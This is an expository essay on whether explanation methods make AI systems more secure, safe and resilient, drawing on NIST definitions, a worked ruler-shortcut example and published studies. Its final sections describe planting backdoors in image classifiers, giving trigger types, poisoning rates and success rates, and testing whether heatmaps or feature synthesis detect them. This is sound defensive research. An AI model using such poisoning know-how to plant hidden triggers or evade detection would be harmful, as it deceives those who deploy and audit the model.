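# Using Explanations of AI Systems to Improve Their Security and Safety

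## What resilience means and what explanation methods do

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of computer science that develops tools for finding out why an AI system produced a particular output. These tools are needed because engineers train modern systems instead of writing their rules by hand. To produce a neural network that recognises tumours, for example, a training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network's outputs are right on a large set of examples. A person who reads those numbers learns almost nothing about how the network reaches an answer. An explanation method is any procedure that shows a person or another program what an output depends on or what the system represents internally.

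Researchers usually justify work on explaining AI systems by its promise for trust, accountability and legal compliance (Zhang, Wang and Hermanns, 2026, *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI*). Explanations might also help a system survive attacks and accidents. They could expose a weakness before an attacker finds it, or warn an operator that a model has started to rely on the wrong part of its input. Without clear definitions, it is hard to judge whether explanations do this better than tools that use fewer resources, because the literature uses the terms security, safety, robustness and resilience in overlapping ways.

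### Security, safety, robustness and resilience

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines all four terms. Its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the agency's framework for managing AI risk, describes a safe system as one that does not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. A secure system keeps its data confidential, its workings intact and its service available by preventing unauthorised access and use. Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances. For a single model, that mostly means behaving correctly when the inputs change, whether by chance or through an attack. Most security problems differ from most safety problems because they involve an attacker, who can adapt. For example, a faulty camera and a doctored photograph can both lead to a missed cancer, but the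 person who doctored the photograph will try another method if the first one fails.

Resilience is the loosest of the four terms. NIST's online glossary lists about ten definitions from different documents. One widely reused definition is the ability to prepare for and adapt to changing conditions, and to withstand and recover quickly from disruptions, whether the cause is a deliberate attack, an accident or a natural event. *Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence* (Eigner, Eresheim et al., 2021) merges the glossary's entries into one definition with three stages: prepare for disruptive events, keep essential functions going through them (in a degraded state if necessary), and return to full operation in good time. NIST's AI framework defines resilience more narrowly, emphasizing the return to normal function, and treats it as part of security. From here on, resilience has the wider meaning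 of a system's ability to withstand attacks, faults and unexpected conditions, and to recover from them. It therefore covers both security and safety, and robustness is one part of it.

A classifier can be robust to small changes in its input even though the system around it is not resilient. For example, a clinic might use a classifier to sort photographs of skin lesions into harmless and suspicious. Its engineers have hardened the classifier against adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered slightly to make a model get them wrong, so small changes to the pixels no longer affect the answer. Then the clinic buys a new camera that gives every picture a yellow cast, and the classifier starts to miss melanomas. This is a distribution shift, which means that the data in use no longer resemble the training data. The classifier still returns an answer for every photograph. No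 component compares the new pictures with the old ones, nobody gets an alarm, and the clinic has no second reader to fall back on.

Ordinary monitoring can easily miss failures like this one. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) describes this problem for AI in financial services, where regulators already require firms to test how well they withstand outages. A monitor that checks only whether a service is available will report good health while the service's decisions get worse.

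Engineers in aviation, rail and car manufacturing have distinguished robustness from resilience more exactly. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) describes widening zones around a machine-learning component. In the innermost zone, the component meets the conditions its designers planned for. In the next, conditions are abnormal but robustness keeps the output correct. Beyond that, the component fails, but other parts of the system stop the failure from spreading. A monitor detects the error, a duplicate component outvotes the faulty one, or a switch transfers control to a simpler program with stronger guarantees. Past the last boundary, the whole system fails. In this account, resilience begins where the component's robustness ends. A rather fragile model can therefore be part of a resilient system, provided that something reliable surrounds it.

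Delseny and colleagues treat resilience as a synonym of fault tolerance. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (2026), which deals with AI spread across many small devices, distinguishes the two. It uses fault tolerance only for failures that designers listed in advance, while resilience must include adapting to and recovering from failures that nobody foresaw.

Resilience can also be measured, at least in simulation. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) proposes metrics for AI agents that relieve overloaded power lines. The method runs the same agent with and without a disturbance and plots the reward (the agent's score) for each episode. The area between the two curves is the total loss. Two other metrics count the episodes from the disturbance to the lowest score, and from there to the best score afterwards. If two agents both fall from 100 points to 60, but one is back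 at 100 after two episodes and the other needs twenty, the second is much less resilient.

Recovery matters all the more because prevention cannot stop every attack. Guardrails are rules meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. In 2026, Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new attacks, making continual updates, and planning how to limit the damage and restore service quickly when an attack succeeds.

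### The families of explanation

An attribution map gives each part of an input a score for its contribution to the output. Drawn over an image, it becomes a heatmap. Gradient methods measure how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. SmoothGrad averages that quantity over noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients adds it up along a path from a blank image to the real one. These are white-box methods, which need access to the model's internals. LIME and the general form of SHAP are black-box methods, which need only inputs and outputs. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. SHAP comes from cooperative game theory, in which a payout must be divided fairly among players. It treats the input's features as the players and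 the model's output as the payout. A feature's score is the average change in output when that feature is added, taken over every order in which the features could be added. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output. The number of feature combinations doubles with each extra feature, so programs usually estimate the average from a sample.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the model would have approved a loan if the applicant's income had been £3,000 higher. A program finds the explanation by searching for the smallest such change. Several different counterfactuals for one decision are often more useful than a single one because they let a person choose among remedies. The search closely resembles the search for an adversarial example and differs mainly in purpose, since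 an attacker wants a change that nobody notices rather than one that makes sense to a person.

Other methods examine a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. Delseny and colleagues describe an early proposal to record the patterns of active neurons during training and raise an alert when a new pattern appears in use, but they add that nobody could yet guarantee that such monitors were reliable. A more targeted method is the probe, a small classifier trained to detect one property, such as harmful intent, from the activations. These methods can detect information that never reaches the output, but they require access to the model's internals, which outside users of a commercial system rarely have.

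Language models can also explain their answers in words. Many write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and all of them will produce a justification afterwards if asked. Such text is easy to produce, and people can read it without special training. However, the model generates it word by word, like all its other output, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation matches the computation behind the answer. Reasoning written before the answer is more likely to be informative because it is part of the input from which the model generates the answer, whereas a justification written afterwards cannot have influenced the answer.

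### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what drives the model's output. It is plausible when it agrees with what a person expects to see. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) warns that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. It compared six attribution methods on image classifiers whose training had included guidance about explanations, and scored the heatmaps by how well they agreed with the foreground of the image, where a person would expect the evidence to be. Gains in plausibility carried over unevenly from one method to another, so the same model can look sensible under one method and less sensible under another.

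The gap exists because people judge an explanation's plausibility by comparing it with what they know about the subject. A dermatologist will find a heatmap centred on the lesion convincing, because that is where a dermatologist would look. If the classifier relied on something at the edge of the photograph, the heatmap is both wrong and reassuring, which is probably the worst combination for safety. Agreement between several methods provides only limited assurance, because they can all make the same mistake.

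Testing faithfulness requires an intervention. Zhang and colleagues point to perturbation tests, in which an experimenter changes the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and checks whether the output changes as it should. These tests can mislead, because a photograph with a grey square pasted over it is unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) criticizes attribution more broadly, arguing that scores based on association can at best suggest hypotheses, and that a causal claim needs evidence of what happens when someone changes a variable. That seems right, though a good hypothesis is still useful to an engineer who doesn't have one.

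### A worked example: the ruler in the photograph

An invented classifier illustrates these ideas. It uses three numbers taken from a photograph of a skin lesion. The first two are the lesion's size and texture relative to the average lesion, so 0 is average and 1 is well above average. The third is 1 if a ruler appears in the photograph and 0 if not. In this example, doctors tended to place a ruler beside lesions that already worried them, so rulers were correlated with cancer in the training photographs. The classifier has learned a weight of 0.4 for size, 0.3 for texture and 2.0 for the ruler. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds the results and labels any total above zero as suspicious.

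For a large, irregular lesion photographed with a ruler, the input is (1, 1, 1) and the score is 0.4 + 0.3 + 2.0 = 2.7. The attribution consists of those three terms. The ruler contributes 2.0, or 74% of the score, but has no medical meaning. In a linear model like this one, the attribution is exactly faithful. Integrated Gradients and SHAP return the same three numbers if the reference point is an average lesion without a ruler.

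SHAP's attributions depend on the choice of reference. If half of the reference photographs contained a ruler, SHAP would attribute only 2.0 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.0 to the ruler. A feature can also account for a large share of the score without deciding the outcome. Without the ruler, the score would be 0.7, which is still above zero, so the label would stay the same.

The ruler does decide the outcome for other patients. Suppose a small melanoma with an irregular texture is photographed at home without a ruler. Its input is (−1, 1, 0) and its score is −0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1, so the classifier labels it harmless. With a ruler in the picture, the score would be 1.9 and the classifier would flag it. This is a safety problem. It is also a security problem, because anyone who wants a harmless mole flagged, perhaps to support an insurance claim, only has to put a ruler next to it.

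### From explanation to resilience

Zhang and colleagues name three ways explanations might make a system more secure and safe: identifying vulnerabilities, supporting monitoring and enhancing robustness. Recovery requires a fourth, learning from failures.

Finding weaknesses before use is the most natural of these. A developer who computes attributions for a few hundred test photographs will repeatedly see the ruler ranked among the most influential features. The developer could easily miss the problem by checking only accuracy, since the test photographs probably came from the same doctors with the same rulers.

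While a system is in use, explanations could feed a runtime monitor, a component that watches the system and raises an alarm or intervenes. In the clinic, the monitor might send a photograph to a dermatologist whenever more than half of the score came from outside the lesion. In 2021, Delseny and colleagues considered a related rule, which treats a decision as suspicious if no explanation is available, but they thought it would be hard to apply.

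Strengthening the model means changing it so that it stops relying on the wrong feature. Here an engineer could set the ruler's weight to zero. In a deep network no single weight corresponds to the ruler, so the engineer would have to retrain the model, perhaps penalizing attribution outside the lesion.

*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes two aims an investigator may have when learning from a failure. One is to find what would have avoided the outcome, so as to repair the system. The other is to find what would reproduce the outcome, so as to study it and test the repair. Finding one does not automatically reveal the other. For the missed melanoma, adding a ruler would have avoided the error, but it would be an absurd repair. The conditions that reproduce the error (a small lesion, an irregular texture, no ruler) are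 more useful because they describe a group of patients whom the clinic should now recall.

### What counts as success

Describing these routes does little to prove that they work. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, argues that explanations meant for debugging or oversight should connect to the actions they are supposed to enable. A stricter test is to measure an explanation's uplift, which is how much better the task goes with the explanation than without it. The fair comparison is with the best method that doesn't use the explanation. Suppose a monitor based on heatmaps catches 80 of 100 dangerous errors. If a monitor that uses only the classifier's confidence catches 78, with the same number of false alarms, the uplift is two errors.

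The ruler case shows how the comparison can depend on what the developer already suspects. A developer who suspects the ruler can crop it out of the photographs and run the classifier again, which takes little effort and gives direct evidence of cause. An attribution map adds little to that test, but it is much more useful when nobody has thought of rulers.

Published studies often don't measure how much explanations help. *SoK* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 300 papers on explanation in computer security and classified 75 studies in detail. Of these, 58% aimed to help model users, such as malware analysts, make decisions. Yet researchers tested the explanations on users in only 14% of cases.

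For security, it also matters whether an explanation holds up against an attacker. Nadeem and colleagues count adversaries among the people who use explanations, along with a model's users and designers. An attacker can study explanations to find a model's weak points, or tamper with an explanation so that a wrong answer comes with an innocent-looking heatmap. If a clinic showed every patient the scores for size, texture and ruler, fraudulent patients would learn what to put in the photograph.

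## The proposal to make resilience a goal of explanation

Researchers in different disciplines set many goals for explanations, such as trust, accountability and legal compliance. Zhang and colleagues collected about fifty of these goals from the literature, which calls them desiderata. They argue that no explanation method can serve them all at once, and that many depend on others. If researchers knew which goals came first, they could divide the work into tasks small enough to solve and measure. In this scheme, resilience is one step in a chain, between an AI system's robustness and its performance.

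### Three labels for each goal

Zhang and colleagues describe each goal by its target, its functional role and its mode of justification. The target is whatever has to meet the goal, which can be the AI system, the explanation method, the explanation itself, a person or an institution. For example, safety is a demand on the system, faithfulness is a demand on the explanation method, and trust is a state of a person.

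The functional role is what the goal is for. A goal may serve knowledge, guide action, reduce harm, shape how people understand and experience the system, or support a moral or legal justification.

The mode of justification is the kind of reason someone can give for wanting the goal. Accuracy is justified by measurement, simplicity by its usefulness as a means to something else, and respect for autonomy by an ethical commitment. Legal compliance belongs to a higher-order group of goals, which are justified by rules about how far other requirements apply.

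Fairness is one of the examples Zhang and colleagues give. Its target is the system, and its role is protective because it prevents discriminatory harm. Its justification is harder to place because formal definitions of fairness can conflict. One requires a positive prediction to be equally reliable for every group, and another requires equal error rates across groups. An imperfect classifier generally cannot satisfy both when the predicted condition is more common in one group than in another. Somebody has to choose between the definitions by appeal to a law or policy, so Zhang and colleagues place fairness in the higher-order group.

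### The graph for human oversight

To work out which goals depend on which, the authors start from a concrete situation. In their first case, an organisation has put an AI system to work and needs a person to oversee it. The overseer has to reject malicious inputs and correct the system's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues reduce this to two final goals. One is responsibility, which requires an overseer who knows enough about the decision, can change it, has self-control and has suitable intentions. The other is performance. They then work backwards to whatever each goal presupposes and draw the result as a graph. The part that concerns resilience is a chain:

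robustness of the explanation method → robustness of the AI system → resilience (security and safety) → performance

An arrow from one goal to another means that people can meaningfully pursue the second only once they have met the first. The arrows represent prerequisites of knowledge, technique or interaction, not strict logical or causal relations, so a single exception would not refute one. But if engineers routinely reach a goal without its supposed prerequisite, the arrow is either wrong or needs a narrower meaning.

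Zhang and colleagues next assess how close each goal is to practical use. They consider a goal ready if it has a clear definition, a formal expression, an algorithm that achieves it and a measure of success. Faithfulness and both kinds of robustness meet these criteria. Zhang and colleagues consider resilience well defined and note that engineers already achieve it at system level without explanations. However, they write that its role as a goal of explanation "remains largely unexplored", and they set it as a task for future research.

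Calling resilience "well defined" is an overstatement. The paper equates resilience with security and safety, but its vocabulary has entries for both of those terms and none for resilience, and neither entry mentions recovery.

The second case is a legal audit, a mandatory check before a system may enter the market. Resilience appears in this graph too, but the paper classes it as epistemic (concerned with knowledge) here and as protective in the oversight case. For example, a dermatologist who works with the lesion classifier from the previous section needs it to withstand the clinic's new camera, while an auditor, who has no part in treating the patients, needs to find out whether it would. Because the auditor relies on explanations for information, the paper makes accessible and understandable explanations a prerequisite for every system-level goal in the audit. It adds that most of these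 properties already have measures that don't involve explanations. How explanations could demonstrate or certify them is again largely unexplored, except for fairness.

### Testing the chain

Zhang and colleagues support each link of the resilience chain with a few words and no experiment. They describe their graphs as conceptual models based on their own judgement, accept that other analyses are possible, and call for studies to test the arrows. The chain still matters in practice, because anyone who took it at face value would fix the explanation methods before trying to harden the system.

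The link from resilience to performance holds best for oversight, the case it was proposed for. Performing well there includes rejecting malicious inputs and correcting errors, so a system that cannot cope with attacks performs badly almost by definition. The link holds mostly because this kind of performance already includes a good part of resilience. It is weaker for a lesion classifier, which can sort photographs accurately for years in a clinic with no backup or alarm, while its engineers meaningfully improve its accuracy.

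Robustness can partly replace resilience, so it is hardly a precondition for resilience. Delseny and colleagues hold that resilience begins where a component's robustness ends. They list as an open problem how to make models "robust by design" and so reduce the need for resilience in the surrounding system.

This substitution has a limit, because duplicate components protect a system only if they fail on different cases. Suppose three lesion classifiers each miss 10% of melanomas, and the clinic follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority misses 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%. If all three learned from the same photographs and rely on the same rulers, they miss the same patients, and the majority still misses 10%. Delseny and colleagues suggest varying the training data, the type of model or the sensors, but warn that it is difficult to show how far this prevents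 shared errors. So when the backups are also learned models, resilience does depend on how robust they are.

The link from robust explanations to a robust system is the hardest to defend, because the first is not a technical prerequisite for the second. Engineers can harden a model by training it on correctly labeled adversarial examples, which involves no explanations. They can also check the result without them. The stress test of robustness that Zhang and colleagues cite, a benchmark published by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich in 2019, measures how often a classifier errs on blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded images.

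The dependence may even run the other way, with robust explanations depending on a robust system. The 2026 paper defines a robust explanation as one that changes little when the input changes a little, and that generalizes well. Suppose a brittle classifier attends to the border of a lesion, but switches to a speck of dust when a few pixels change. A faithful heatmap has to move from the border to the dust too, and one that stayed on the border would be robust but wrong. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) similarly wrote in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a widely used survey of the field, that unstable models should not produce trustworthy interpretations. Zhang and colleagues state a general rule that goals for explanations presuppose goals for the system, but in the oversight graph they place the explanation goals underneath and don't explain the reversal.

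A fragile model can also have stable explanations. In the linear lesion classifier, raising the size measurement by 0.1 changes one attribution by 0.04 and doesn't change the others, so the explanation is both stable and exactly faithful. But adding a ruler to the picture flips the small melanoma's label.

Some philosophers use "robust" in another sense, but this doesn't connect explanation to resilience either. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) calls an explanation robust only if different methods with the same goal produce consistent results. The methods must be comparable, so it would make no sense to check a SHAP explanation of a model's overall behaviour against a LIME explanation of one decision. Agreement between methods makes it less likely that a result is an artefact of one of them, but it doesn't make the model any harder to fool.

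*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, offers a more cautious ordering. It treats seven requirements as separate dimensions but suggests a loose hierarchy among them, in which an explanation should be technically reliable before it matters whether it is short and plausible. This hierarchy only orders the qualities of an explanation. The contested claim is that a quality of the explanation leads to a quality of the system, which is a much larger step.

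The arrow makes most sense as a claim about knowledge. An auditor who judges a model's robustness by its heatmaps needs heatmaps that don't shift at random. Otherwise, the auditor can't tell whether a change in a heatmap came from the model or the explanation method. This prerequisite applies only to people who rely on explanations to assess robustness. An auditor who runs the classifier on yellow-tinted photographs and counts the errors doesn't need stable heatmaps.

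### A property of the system or a goal of explanation

Zhang and colleagues provide a good argument against treating resilience as a goal of explanation. They warn that people often use explanations to assess goals that concern the system, such as safety. What a goal concerns is separate from how people assess it, and someone who confuses the two may try to fix a biased system by redesigning its explanations. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that goals concerning the system require changes to the system's design or training. Resilience belongs to the system, as health belongs to a patient. An explanation should be faithful and timely, just as a blood test ordered for the sake of a patient's health should be accurate and quick.

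*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021), also co-authored by Hermanns, had already drawn a similar distinction. A system satisfies a goal substantially when it has the property in question, and epistemically, for a particular person, when that person can tell whether and how far the system has that property. Explanations can help satisfy any goal epistemically, but they don't always help satisfy it substantially.

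How closely assessing a property is tied to increasing it depends on the goal. A user who understands a system's recommendation can judge how much freedom it leaves and can also decide more freely. By contrast, a regulator who discovers that a system breaks an ethical rule has not made it more ethical, because engineers still have to change it. Resilience seems closer to the ethical case, since a developer who learns that a classifier depends on rulers still has to fix it. The usual definitions do not separate assessing from increasing. Both papers describe the safety goal as to "assess and increase a system's safety", although explanations may help a great deal with assessing and hardly at all with increasing.

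Zhang and colleagues could give a strong reply. In the oversight case, the system consists of the model and the person who watches it, and its resilience depends on whether the two together catch dangerous errors. Suppose the dermatologist sees a heatmap centred on the ruler and overrules the classifier. The explanation then helped stop the error from reaching the patient, as a monitor or a backup component would, and was not only a means of assessing resilience. The dermatologist's understanding therefore contributes to resilience itself, just as a user's understanding contributes to their freedom to decide.

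This reply justifies calling resilience a goal of explanation, at least where a person or a program acts on the explanation. It also gives a reason to want robust explanations, since a heatmap that shifts at random gives unreliable warnings. But it supports a different graph, in which the arrow runs directly from the explanation method to resilience and bypasses the robustness of the model, which remains as fragile as before. The test for explanations is also harder, because an explanation that counts as part of the system has to be judged against other parts that engineers could install instead, such as a second classifier or a rule that sends every low-confidence case to a doctor.

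### Earlier lists and earlier doubts

The idea that explanations could make systems safer is older than the 2026 paper, but it was marginal in the field. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues reviewed about 400 publications and extracted nine goals: trustworthiness, causality, transferability, informativeness, confidence, fairness, accessibility, interactivity and privacy awareness. The list omits security, safety and resilience. The nearest goal is confidence, which the survey describes as a generalization of robustness and stability, though the survey's introduction mentions that interpretability can help with robustness by revealing adversarial changes that could alter a prediction.

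Langer and colleagues included robustness, safety and security in their list two years later. They drew on more than 100 publications and recorded whether each source had tested its claim that explanations serve a given goal. They found four sources for robustness, seven for safety and four for security, none of which had tested the claim. Of the nearly 80 sources for trust, eleven had run tests, and only two of those found clear support. Zhang and colleagues therefore joined two existing goals under the name of resilience and gave them a place in an order of dependence. The lack of evidence they describe was already visible in 2021.

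In the same year, Delseny and colleagues doubted that explanations would work as monitors in practice, although they conceded that models without explanations may be harder to monitor. Their white paper concerns industries where a system must be certified before anyone may rely on it.

The white paper's discussion of human operators suggests some of the difficulties. When an automated vehicle hands control back to its driver, the driver has very little time to grasp the situation, the reason for the handover and the available actions. Understanding the model's internal logic is unnecessary then and may even be counterproductive. A doctor who reviews a machine's diagnosis has more time, and the white paper describes explanations as definitely required in that case. According to the white paper, they should also be useful after an accident, when investigators need to find the cause and work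 out which other situations the same fault affects. But methods for producing accurate explanations were not fully reliable, and concrete ways to show that an explanation was correct were still lacking. The white paper excludes cybersecurity, so these doubts apply mainly to safety.

Wiggerthale and Reich (2024), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Critical Decision Systems*, tried to turn the idea into a procedure. They searched two computing libraries for work on explanation in critical fields such as medicine, transport and energy, and narrowed 508 publications to 84. Most of these aimed at least partly at increasing users' trust. From the studies that addressed safety more directly, Wiggerthale and Reich derived a framework with three layers:

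- **Reliability:** the developer uses explanations to find bias, improve accuracy and make the model more robust.
- **Validation:** a human expert works with the model in realistic conditions, sees an explanation and a warning when the model is uncertain, and corrects its mistakes. The developer then retrains the model on the corrections.
- **Verification:** the developer examines the model's behaviour over particular ranges of input and specifies where people may safely use it.

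The end user then goes through the layers in reverse. A doctor would check that the patient falls within the approved range, inspect the explanation, and finally compare the prediction with medical experience.

Verification is the most promising use of explanations but the hardest to achieve. In one study in the review, researchers derived a decision tree from a black-box cancer classifier as an explanation, then used formal methods to check the tree's decisions. Because they checked the tree, any guarantee extends to the original classifier only as far as the tree imitates it faithfully. Many explanation methods are also too slow to cover every prediction in applications such as network intrusion detection.

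Wiggerthale and Reich acknowledged that nobody had validated their framework in real use. *Operationalizing the R4VR-Framework* (2025) takes a first step toward doing so by applying it to the inspection of steel surfaces. It also relaxes their original requirement that a human make every final decision, because a factory may have to examine thousands of images a day. The resulting system combines heatmaps with uncertainty detection and a set of diverse models, and it misclassified fewer than 0.1% of images without any of these safeguards flagging the error. But that figure is for all three mechanisms together, and a system without the heatmaps might come close to it.

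## Finding hidden shortcuts and backdoors in image classifiers

The invented lesion classifier that relied on rulers has a real counterpart. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs that researchers had used for years. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises local patterns in an image and feeds the summary to a linear model. They scored almost the same on horses, with 81.6% average precision for the network and 80.5% for the older model. But the network's heatmaps marked the horse and rider, while those of the Fisher vector classifier were brightest in the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag at the bottom, usually in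 that corner, because they came from the same horse-themed website.

Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's reactions. The tag is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task.

The heatmaps came from an attribution method called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the model's output score backwards one layer at a time. At each step, LRP divides a neuron's share of the score among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed. For example, if a neuron's share is 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. At the end, every pixel has a share of the score, and these shares add up to the output score.

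Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested the heatmaps by editing photographs. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse.

Like the ruler, the tag is both a safety fault and a security weakness, because the classifier may miss horses in photographs without it and anyone can change the answer by pasting on a small logo. A backdoor works similarly, except that somebody created the association on purpose, typically by adding mislabelled images with a trigger to the training set. The main difference for detection is that the tag appears in ordinary test photographs, where heatmaps can reveal it, whereas an attacker will keep the trigger out of the test data. Heatmaps then cannot reveal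 the trigger until the attack happens.

### Clustering heatmaps

Experts found the tag by looking at heatmaps one at a time, which is slow and expensive. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps into groups so that a person only has to inspect a few from each:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every photograph of one class, such as all the horses.
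2. Shrink the heatmaps to a common size. The study mostly used 20 × 20 cells, but grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave similar results.
3. Link each heatmap to the few others that resemble it most.
4. Count the groups. Let W be a matrix with a 1 for every linked pair and a 0 elsewhere, and let D be a diagonal matrix with each heatmap's number of links. The program computes the eigenvalues of L = D − W, or of a rescaled version of it. Every completely isolated group produces one eigenvalue of zero. Real groups usually overlap a little, so the program looks for several values close to zero followed by a sudden jump.
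5. Show examples from each group to a person, who decides whether the strategy makes sense.

SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horse images. One group showed horses with riders, another showed hurdles and other show-jumping scenery, and the other two showed copyright tags, one in upright photographs and one in wide photographs. The same analysis found only one group in the raw photographs, so the heatmaps added information.

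The researchers already knew about the tag, so finding it again was only a check that the method works. The aeroplane class provides better evidence, because experts had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing its shortcut. The neural network needed square inputs, so the software padded oblong photographs by repeating the border pixels. In aeroplane pictures, this mostly produced strips of plain blue, which the network had learned to use. SpRAy showed that the aeroplane heatmaps fell into distinct groups, and changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output.

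For comparison, the study also looked for suspect classes without using explanations, by finding where the two models' accuracy differed most. This singled out birds, dogs and sheep but missed horses, boats and aeroplanes, where the heatmaps had exposed reliance on tags, water and sky. The heatmaps therefore revealed shortcuts that the comparison method missed, though that method was fairly weak. SpRAy also leaves the hardest judgement to a person, because the algorithm cannot determine whether a cluster of riders is more valid than a cluster of copyright tags. A shortcut that a model uses on every picture of a class might not form a separate cluster.

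### Tests with planted shortcuts

To measure how often explanations miss a fault, researchers have to plant the fault themselves, because a success story like this one doesn't show the misses. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted faults in models trained on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. In the hand task, the model estimated a child's stage of development, and the researchers pasted a hospital tag onto the training X-rays of all the pre-pubertal children. Other models learned to rely on a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To verify that a model had learned its shortcut, the researchers added the tag, stripes or blur to images that the model had put in other classes and counted how many switched to the class it was paired with in training. They called a model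 faulty if more than 85% switched and normal if fewer than 10% did.

They tested four attribution methods, including SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. When the hand X-rays contained the tag, the heatmaps of faulty models were fairly similar to the ideal heatmap, scoring 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. For the blurred background, the scores were only 0.13 to 0.21. The heatmaps also tended to highlight the tag in normal models that didn't use it (0.46 to 0.61), so an engineer who trusted them could have rejected a sound model.

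Adebayo and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They told one group about possible shortcuts and left the other uninformed. Participants saw the predictions of a dog-breed classifier, either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. The first was a SmoothGrad heatmap. Another was TCAV, which scores how strongly a concept chosen by the user, such as floppy ears or stripes, affects a class. The last was a ranking of the training images that had most influenced the prediction. Participants rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the model for use. The medians were:

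| Explanation | Uninformed, normal model | Uninformed, faulty model | Informed, normal model | Informed, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The paper concludes that none of the explanations worked for people who didn't already suspect a shortcut, and that only TCAV worked for those who did. This seems slightly too harsh. Uninformed participants with heatmaps or concept scores rated the faulty model one point below the normal one, while those without explanations rated the two the same. The explanations made people more doubtful, but their median rating of 3 is the middle of the scale and would be unlikely to stop a hospital from installing the model.

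*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes this conclusion, arguing that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts. Its evidence comes from comparing explanations from models with and without the shortcut. A measurable difference between them is useful to a developer who can train both models, but not to a hospital that has bought a single classifier and has no second model for comparison.

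Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), reported a similar pattern in tests with users. Attribution maps were good enough to identify biases in simple settings but ineffective in complex ones. Fel suggests this may be partly because a heatmap shows where the model finds its evidence but not what it finds there. That would fit the results for the blurred background, since even an accurate heatmap would show only that the background matters, not whether the cause was its colour, contents or sharpness.

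### Tests with planted backdoors

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve backdoors in a ResNet-50, a standard network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Four of the triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face that was meant to make the network label any picture a bullfrog. Four were styles, such as jaguar fur texture across the whole image, and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork that was meant to make the network label the photograph a cicada. The researchers altered only one training image in 3,000 for each patch, yet the patches worked on 92% to 98% of the test images they were meant for. The objects worked on 31% to 43%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

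The researchers tested 16 attribution methods under favorable conditions, using 100 images that already contained a patch. They measured how well each heatmap matched the patch's true position. The baseline was an edge detector, which marks outlines in an image without using the network. Only occlusion consistently beat it. Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes. Five other methods, including LIME, were modestly better than the edge detector on average.

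Feature synthesis doesn't need any images that contain the trigger. A program adjusts an artificial picture until the network gives a chosen answer, such as "cicada". If forks cause that answer, something fork-like should appear in the picture. Casper and colleagues tested nine such methods on 1,000 people, with a separate group of 100 for each method and another 100 who saw the output of all nine. Participants had to pick each trigger from eight options, so guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. With the best single method, they were right 49% of the time. Showing all the methods together worked slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. No method made the style triggers recognisable.

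Real debugging is probably harder than this, because an engineer doesn't get a list of eight candidates. Casper and colleagues also note that planted backdoors tend to be unusually strong associations, which makes them easier to find than natural faults.

One of the nine methods found faults that nobody had planted. It first generates an artificial patch that fools the network, then searches a large collection of natural images for ones that produce similar activations. In an ordinary ResNet-18, it found that pasting a picture of a cat onto an envelope could make the network classify the image as "carton", and that the presence of young children could make it classify a tandem bicycle as a tricycle. The method is also an automated attack, and the best-performing methods in the study all came from research on adversarial examples, so it is hard to say how much of their success is due to explanation.

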